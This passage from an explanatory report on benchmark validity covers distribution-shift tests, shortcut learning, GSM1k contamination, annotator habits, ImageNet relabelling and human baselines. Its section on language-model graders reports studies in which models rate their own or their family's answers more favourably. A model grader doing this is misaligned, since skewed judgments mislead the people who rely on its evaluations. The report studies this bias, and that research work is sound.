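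The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 in Engstrom and colleagues' own fit to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 still means that gains on the old test carried over in full, but the range now includes slopes slightly below 1, which would be consistent with a little overfitting. At 0.92, the bottom of the range, PNASNet's 26-point lead over AlexNet on the old test would shrink to about 24 points on the new one.

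The lower scores are still valid, because the models got about 12% more of the new pictures wrong and those pictures had correct labels. Nobody votes on a user's own photographs before a model classifies them, so the score on the harder set may well be the better forecast for a buyer.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had found straight lines for two replications. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other shifted tests, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the same-distribution test, both on the Φ⁻¹ scale. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that a straight line accounts for.

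| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
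| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In tests on CIFAR-10.2 and several other datasets, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind only moved it along the line relating models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the new one. The two accuracies usually differ along this line, so a model can lose many points on the new set and still fall on it. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, is useful for choosing between models, but to forecast a new model's accuracy from it, one first has to test other models in the new setting.

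The original score does not always predict the new one. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so the original score was no help in choosing among them. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit between original and new scores, with an R² of 0.44, but noise with the same statistical pattern as the pictures gave 0.93. A version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test photos was another exception.

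Models that never trained on CIFAR-10 can help explain why accuracy drops on its replications. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and used them, without further training, to sort pictures into CIFAR-10's ten classes. The networks' accuracy fell on the new pictures, but by less than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Their training favoured neither test set, so the drop common to both groups suggests that the new pictures are harder. The additional drop for the ordinary models suggests that training on CIFAR-10 gave them an advantage on the old test.

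### Shifts that leave the shortcut in place

Some researchers took the rising lines as evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice. On the old test, a model that follows a reliable shortcut can beat one that uses the intended feature, but it will lose once the shortcut stops working. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, those that scored higher on the old test would score lower on the new one, and the line would slope downwards.

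Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a different conclusion from the same lines. They argue that the shifted tests are flawed, because most don't change the clues in a way that would hurt a model that uses them. ImageNetV2 was never meant to change them. Its pictures come from the same website, period and searches as the originals, so its cows probably stand on grass about as often. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the team examined image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of shifted tests, and advises researchers to prefer tests on which the line does not appear.

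That advice makes sense for checking whether a training method avoids shortcuts. But a rising line doesn't prove that a test leaves the shortcuts intact. Miller and colleagues mention earlier work that found such lines even on ObjectNet, which was built to vary backgrounds and viewpoints. If a shift makes a clue useless but not misleading, models may still differ mainly in how well they recognise the object, and those that recognise it better will score higher on both tests.

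Models with better accuracy on the original test can do better on shifted data overall but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They used a program to search for the largest group of examples on which models with better original accuracy did worse, then evaluated each group on models that had not been used in the search.

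On chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted scans, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 of them. For wildlife photos from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a group of 1,000 out of 6,122. Such groups are not always large. In PACS, where models recognise objects in sketches, the largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 250 of 3,929 examples.

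The program was searching for a reversal, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. But randomly drawn groups kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost none, so hard or mislabelled cases alone don't explain the result. The correlation also shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. On the 55,000 scans, the better models could be worse by ten points or by a fraction of one, a difference that would matter to a hospital.

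Wrong labels in the training data can also change the direction of the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured digits, in which the colour was a weaker clue in the shifted test than in training. Accuracy on the two tests rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, higher accuracy on one test went with lower accuracy on the other. On satellite pictures with noisy labels, the line still sloped upwards if training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

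Tests for language models have the same weakness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They measured how much each model relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's test questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and calculated the model's relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy on SQuAD and on five other datasets. On their scale, 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

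| Test used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut use |
|---|---|
| NewsQA (shifted) | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (same distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA (shifted) | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions (shifted) | 0.09 |

On two of the five shifted datasets, model rankings were a much worse guide to shortcut use than rankings on the ordinary test. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts, so a dataset from a different source may still contain the same shortcut. A model trained on SearchQA lost about 16% of its accuracy on questions that the shortcuts could not solve, compared with about 3% for the same model trained on SQuAD. The study covers few models and only known shortcuts, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

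### New problems for language models

When a language model scores lower on a new test set, contamination may also be a cause, since the old test items may be in its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied ImageNetV2's approach to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve.

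A second group solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded a problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Large numbers are harder for language models, so Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8k. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Two language models whose training data is older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, but both models were weak, so this check could have missed a real difference.

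The largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k among the tested models was about 8 points. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Small gaps could be due to chance, since the 95% interval on 1,205 problems is about ±2.3 points for a model that solves 80% of them.

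Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept GSM8k out of only this model's training data. They suspect that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

### Memorised or just harder

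A lower score on new items can mean that a model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Testing people on both sets cannot settle which, because items can be harder for models without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old CIFAR-10 pictures and on the new ones that were hardest for models.

Comparing models that had the same score on the old test is more informative. If the new items are only harder, these models' scores should fall by similar amounts, as they did on ImageNetV2. On GSM1k, models with similar GSM8k scores got different scores, and those that scored lower often belonged to the same model families. A general increase in difficulty does not easily explain this pattern.

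Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. A model that has trained on a text usually gives it a higher probability, so they computed

(1/c) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

for the GSM8k test problems, where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, Math-Shepherd, gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked information about GSM8k's solutions. The Llemma models, in contrast, had a few GSM8k problems in their training data and showed hardly any drop.

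Memorised items are therefore only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8k, or kept the version of a model that scored best on it. Choosing a version this way creates an adaptivity gap, which, unlike on ImageNet, may have been much larger for some models than for others.

The results describe models from the first half of 2024. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and once published, it can leak into training data like any other benchmark. A cheaper source of new items is a program that changes the numbers in existing problems each time somebody runs the test. Zhang and colleagues object that this method covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. It may also miss some contamination. In Singh's 2026 experiment with deliberately leaked programming tasks, models kept most of their unfair advantage when he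 reworded the tasks. A model that has seen the old problems may therefore also do too well on the altered ones.

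## Do models learn the task or the habits of the annotators?

The makers of ImageNetV2 and GSM1k copied the original procedures as closely as they could. A model that had learned features of those procedures, rather than the task, could therefore keep its advantage on the new items. Experiments on who wrote the examples provide the most direct evidence that models learn such features.

### A few people write most of the examples

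Dataset makers often choose a small group of good workers and have each write hundreds or thousands of examples. A random split then puts examples from the same workers in both the training set and the test set. Suppose one worker tends to make the correct option the longest. A model can learn this pattern from the worker's training questions and use it on the worker's test questions, but the pattern won't help with questions from anyone else.

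In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MultiNLI, three datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. They trained BERT on each dataset with and without a code identifying the writer. They also held out the examples written by five groups of five less productive workers and compared BERT's accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

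| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the top five writers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Change on new writers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

BERT's accuracy rose on all three datasets when it was given a code identifying each example's writer, even though the writer's identity should be irrelevant to the answer. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT could also often recognise the most productive writers of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA from the text alone, so it could exploit their habits without the code.

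The drops on OpenBookQA are large, but each held-out group had written only about 44 to 131 questions, and some workers may simply write harder ones. To check whether difficulty explained the drops, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on one productive worker's questions at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set. This should make little difference if the questions are just hard, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top workers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MultiNLI.

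MultiNLI still has annotation artifacts. A classifier could correctly label more than half of its test pairs without seeing the premise, because many workers had the same habits. Testing a model on examples from new workers shows whether it relies on individual workers' habits, but the habits that many workers share remain in the test data.

Having the same writers in the training and test data can also make very little difference. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), a model for detecting signs of anxiety in posts scored 90% when the same people's posts could appear in both sets and 89.3% when they could not.

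### Habits that start in the instructions

Some shared habits come from the dataset makers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected the sample questions workers had seen for 14 language benchmarks. They identified the most common word pattern in each benchmark's samples by hand and counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, 73% of the sample questions followed the pattern, as did about 60% of the questions workers wrote.

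The benchmark MC-TACO tests common sense about time. All three of its sample questions about duration contained "how long", as did 88% of the test questions about duration. This could partly reflect the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions with and without seeing samples. The students used "how long" in 68% of their questions when they had samples and in 38% when they had none. For Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell which expressions refer to the same person or thing, the pattern "What is the name" fell from 32% with samples to 8% without. These differences are large, though they come from a small group of students.

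The effect on what a model learns is clearest on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. Its most common question pattern is "how many" followed by words such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on test questions that had it and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on all the questions scored 76.0 and 78.9 on the same two groups, so the first model did badly on the rest because it had learned a narrower task, not because those questions were harder.

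With the full training data, the gap between scores on questions with the pattern and on those without it was usually modest. Averaged over seven datasets, smaller models scored 56.4 with the pattern and 52.4 without it. A larger model, tested on six of the datasets, scored 54.8 with it and 53.4 without it. But these tests cover only the questions that workers thought of. Testing on questions from workers left out of the training data would not help, because those workers would have read the same instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples.

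### How ImageNet got its labels

Annotators can shape a dataset without writing anything. ImageNet's makers searched for pictures one class at a time, so every picture came with a proposed label, and the workers decided only whether it fitted. They had instructions to ignore clutter and did not know the other classes, so a worker looking for a "passenger car" might reasonably tick a school bus, even though "school bus" was a separate class.

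In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked new workers the original question about 10,000 ImageNet test pictures, but tried several labels for each picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When workers instead had to choose the best label for the main object from a list, they chose far fewer labels, so the form of the question had caused much of the confusion.

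Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one named by the official label. Models still predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, when a soldier wears a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, the uniform is usually more prominent, but a model can learn that pictures with both tend to have the label "pickelhaube".

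In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled all 50,000 test pictures. Models proposed labels, and five workers judged each proposal wherever the models did not all agree with the official label. A model's answer counts as correct on these reassessed labels, called ReaL, if it matches any label that the workers' judgments supported. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

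This would happen if the later models had become better at predicting which of several valid labels was the official one. To test that, Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the official label if it identified every valid label and picked one at random. For a picture with k valid labels, the probability is 1/k. Pictures of the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so random picking would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time. An older network, VGG-16, already reached 60.0%, so the advantage over random picking was not entirely new. On "cucumber", however, VGG-16 scored 70.5%, slightly below the 74.2% expected from random picking, while the best model scored 93.2%.

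Beating random picking is weak evidence, because a model that knew nothing about the labelling procedure could do it by always naming the most prominent object, if the official label usually named that object. The 650 pictures that Tsipras and colleagues found are better evidence, because their official labels name something that people do not consider the main object.

Most researchers still use the original labels in 2026. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 pictures with seven trained annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had several valid labels.

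The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but left EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, at about 91%. Among pictures with one valid label, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% where the old label was right. Where the old label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. This reversal suggests that EVA-02 may have learned some of the old labelling errors. The reversal may be exaggerated, though, because the annotators could see suggestions from other models, including multimodal language models, which may have biased the new labels towards answers that GPT-5.4 would also give.

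Tests made of pictures that models fail on have a higher share of wrong labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the pictures in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabeled.

### When a language model writes the test

Language models now do much of the annotators' work. A model that writes a benchmark's questions and reference answers may have an advantage when it is evaluated on that benchmark.

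In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage for seven models. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. On average, this relative score was 0.103 higher on a mathematics test the model had written itself than on one written by people, and the difference was 0.058 for a test of language understanding.

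They then isolated three possible causes. To measure the effect of style, they had the model reword questions written by people. For topic choice, they used the model's own questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them instead of a person. For errors in the answer key, they kept the human questions and graded the model against its own answers.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
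|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The effects overlap, so they do not add up to the totals. Wrong answers in the key matter most because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. A shared style contributed little.

Style may matter more where a model writes poorly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate one another's texts into English. When a separate program graded the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, which is large for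 a ranking of three models. Each model's texts were repetitive in their own way. The result may not carry over to widely spoken languages, where all three models translated almost perfectly and any advantage was hard to measure.

Other studies found little or no such advantage. For *DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, three models from different companies each wrote 684 candidate items. After accounting for the ability of each tested model, the researchers found no systematic advantage for models from the same company as the writer. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that none of four model families came first on the test it had written. This is weaker evidence, since a mediocre family can have an advantage on its own test and still not come first.

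A model-written test can differ from a human-written one even when it doesn't favour the model that wrote it. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a reading test about negation. The new versions often followed the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written versions and ranked the models differently.

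### When a language model grades the answers

The simplest test for favouritism in a model grader, whether it prefers its own family's answers to others, can mislead because those answers may be better or worse than the rest. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. By the simple test, Qwen looked very biased and Yi hardly at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When they instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

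Judges may favor answers from their own family partly because they give higher ratings to predictable text. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability in its own family's answers as in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, although that does not prove that predictability caused the effect. Controlling for a broader measure of similarity in style and meaning made no difference.

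The preference persists in recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. They calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge,

where rank 1 is best. An answer that the others placed fifth on average and its own model placed fourth would have a bias of 1. The average was 1.22, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The judges did not see who had written what, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Since the formula compares models only with one another, it does not establish which judge a doctor would agree with.

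When a program can check the answers, researchers can tell favouritism from good judgment. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass particular tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it would pass if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. Such mistakes were rare, as 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. But a model that makes an error about a problem when writing the code may well repeat it when judging, as can happen with a self-written answer key. A majority vote among five model families reduced but did not remove the bias on another test.

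The bias does not always change the outcome. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each gave its own system 5 or 6 points more than the other judge did on one measure, but both judges ranked the four systems in the same order. On a second measure, GPT-5.4 scored its own system lower than Gemini 3.1 did.

A judge may also favour models from other companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore only partly protects against this bias.

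### Annotators who disagree may both be right

Using a single official label assumes that each item has one correct answer, but a picture of a monitor on a desk can correctly be labeled "monitor" or "desk", and people can reasonably differ over whether a joke is offensive. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about natural language inference persisted as they collected more ratings, so it was not just noise. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators.

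Some disagreements do have a right answer. One ImageNet photo is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder. The two species look almost the same to a non-expert, so collecting more votes would not have helped.

Where several views are legitimate, researchers can keep the individual labels and compare a model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. One measure is the Manhattan distance,

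d = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post offensive. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9 is at a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while one that gives it 0.45 is at 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Scoring against the majority label would count the first model as right and the second as wrong, although the second describes the annotators better. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) also separates the items on which annotators agreed from those on which they did not, so that a good score on the easy cases cannot hide a poor one on the contested ones.

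Disagreement also affects how to interpret a test on new annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) distinguishes an instance split, which holds out texts, from an annotator split, which holds out people. If the annotators wrote the examples, a drop in performance on new people suggests that the model relied on the old writers' habits, provided the new examples are not simply harder. If the annotators gave opinions, the drop may only mean that the model cannot predict the opinions of people outside its training data. Either way, the dataset has to record which annotator produced each example or label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a competition for models that predict disagreement, acknowledges that every annotator in its test sets also appeared in the training data, so the competition could not measure how well the models handle new annotators.

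## When is the human score on a benchmark too high or too low?

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark under stated conditions. Researchers compare models with this score, and a model that exceeds it is often called "superhuman". Even careful people rarely score 100%, because when annotators disagree about an item, they cannot all match its official answer. The same test can also produce very different baselines, depending on who takes it, their training, pay and time, whether the score describes one person or a vote of several, and which items the benchmark's makers kept.

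### Dropping the items that people get wrong

Benchmark makers often remove items that annotators got wrong or disagreed about, because the labels may be faulty. This also removes items that are simply hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the candidate items are easy and 20% are hard, and that people are right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. On the whole pool, a person scores on average

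0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

Now keep only the items that three annotators all got right. An easy item survives with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a hard one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The easy share of the surviving items is

(0.8 × 0.729) / (0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.125) ≈ 96%,

so a fresh annotator, who played no part in the selection, scores about 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 88%. The calculation assumes that all annotators are equally able, that there are only two levels of difficulty, and that errors on items of the same difficulty are independent. If some items mislead almost everybody, the filter will raise the score by more.

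A model that is right on 82% of both the easy and the hard items would match people on the full pool. After the filter, it would still score 82% but appear six points worse than people. Taking the majority vote of three annotators has a similar effect without removing any items. The majority is right on 97.2% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, which is also about 88% of the full pool.

The human baseline rises further when the same answers are used both to select the tasks and to calculate the human score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of tasks that people should find easy. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers kept only the tasks that at least three of the four had solved, then cut those to 136.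 Of the original answers to those 136 tasks, 90.8% were right.

The filter explains the whole increase. About 159 of the candidate tasks had four right answers and 92 had three, so accuracy on the tasks that passed was already (159 × 4 + 92 × 3)/(251 × 4) ≈ 90.8% before the second cut. New people would probably score lower. The human test was meant to check that the tasks were easy, and it did that reasonably well, but 90.8% is a poor estimate of how often people get them right. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but those scores are for the full benchmark, which adds three variants of each task.

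Filtering the test items can even change whether humans or models score higher. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. Five crowdworkers labelled each of up to 500 items per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman also calculated scores on only the items where all five workers gave the same answer, whether or not it matched the official label.

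| Task | People, all sampled items | BERT, full test set | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 80.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |

On MRPC and QNLI, BERT scored higher than the workers on the full test but lower on the unanimous items. Nangia and Bowman think the filter removed both items that were hard to judge and items that their instructions did not explain well. BERT had less trouble with the poorly explained items because it had seen many more examples. For QQP, it trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers saw 20, and Nangia and Bowman could not find concise instructions that matched the official labels. When trained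 on only 1,000 pairs, BERT scored 77.8%, less than the workers. The 80.4% is therefore probably too low as a measure of how well people can tell whether two questions ask the same thing, while the 89.4% is too high as a measure of how well they do on ordinary pairs.

### Workers with a minute per question

GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in May 2019. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that models based on BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa model at 90.3, just above the human baseline of 89.8.

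In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from for SuperGLUE's ten tasks and two versions of SQuAD, a test in which a reader marks the answer to a question in a passage.

| Test | Who answered | Pay per hour | Basis of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ and five other SuperGLUE tasks | Crowdworkers at or above the median in a training round | $23.75 | Vote of five |
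| RTE (SuperGLUE) | Crowdworkers with at least 65% in training | $17 | Vote of five on 500 items |
| WiC (SuperGLUE) | Annotators without dictionary definitions | Not stated | Average of individual scores on 300 items |
| MultiRC (SuperGLUE) | Four native speakers | Not stated | Vote of four on 166 items |
| SQuAD1.1 | Crowdworkers advised to take 24 seconds per question | $9 | One worker's answer, compared with the others' |
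| SQuAD2.0 | Crowdworkers asked to take a minute per question | $10.50 | Vote, with 4.8 answers per question on average |

Some of these choices raise the human score and others lower it. Excluding the weaker workers and taking a vote of five gives a higher score than a typical worker would get alone. On SQuAD1.1, by contrast, a worker who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others could be counted as wrong. The best systems outscored people by 8.3 points in exact matches on SQuAD1.1 and by 4.1 points on SQuAD2.0, which used a vote, but the two versions also differ in their questions.

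Workers on ReCoRD, another SuperGLUE task, earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to the systems' large lead over humans. This is plausible, but none of these tests varied pay while keeping everything else the same, so nobody can say how much it lowered the human score.

On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 of 3,245 items and scored 89.0%. The 95% interval for that score is about ±6 points, which includes one leading system's score of 92.4%. DeBERTa's overall lead of half a point over the human score is even weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

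Faulty labels also lower human scores more than those of trained systems, since a system can learn the patterns behind them. One MultiRC item labels "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a conference to judge six items from WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On three items, more people disagreed with the official label than agreed with it. For example, 18 people thought "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world". Six items are too few to estimate how common such disagreement is.

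Declerck and colleagues conclude that the published scores gave no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but also no evidence that people were still better.

### The one person behind "human-level" ImageNet

For years, researchers compared image classifiers with a human error rate of about 5% on ImageNet, a figure that came from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two annotators chose up to five of 1,000 labels for each picture, with 13 example pictures per class to help them. An answer counted as correct if the official label was among those chosen.

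The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 test pictures at about one per minute and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 competition, had error rates of 6.8% and 5.8% on the same two sets, so it was worse than the first person and better than the second. Of the 204 pictures that both people labelled, they both got 2.4% wrong. The same small experiment could have supported a human error rate of 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%.

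Training probably explains much of the gap between the two annotators. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the correct class was on the list, compared with about a quarter of the first's. Another 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between closely related classes, such as similar animals. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people can tell them all apart.

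Claims to have beaten people on ImageNet first appeared in early 2015, when Kaiming He and colleagues presented a network in a paper with "Surpassing human-level performance" in its title. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year collecting a better human baseline for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They dropped the five-guess rule because it makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, for example, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five. Instead, each person or model gave one answer, which counted as correct if it matched any valid label, much as with the reassessed labels of Beyer and colleagues.

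Three of the researchers first reviewed 182,597 model predictions on 40,683 pictures to decide which labels were valid. After a six-month break, all five labellers trained on other pictures, practised telling similar animals apart and wrote a guide to the classes. They then labelled 2,000 pictures over four weeks, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues.

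| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Weakest labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, an older network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

All five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy do not hold for well-trained people. By 2020, the best model was more accurate than some of the labellers on ImageNet, but every labeller beat it on ImageNetV2. The labellers' scores on the two sets differed by less than a point, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2.

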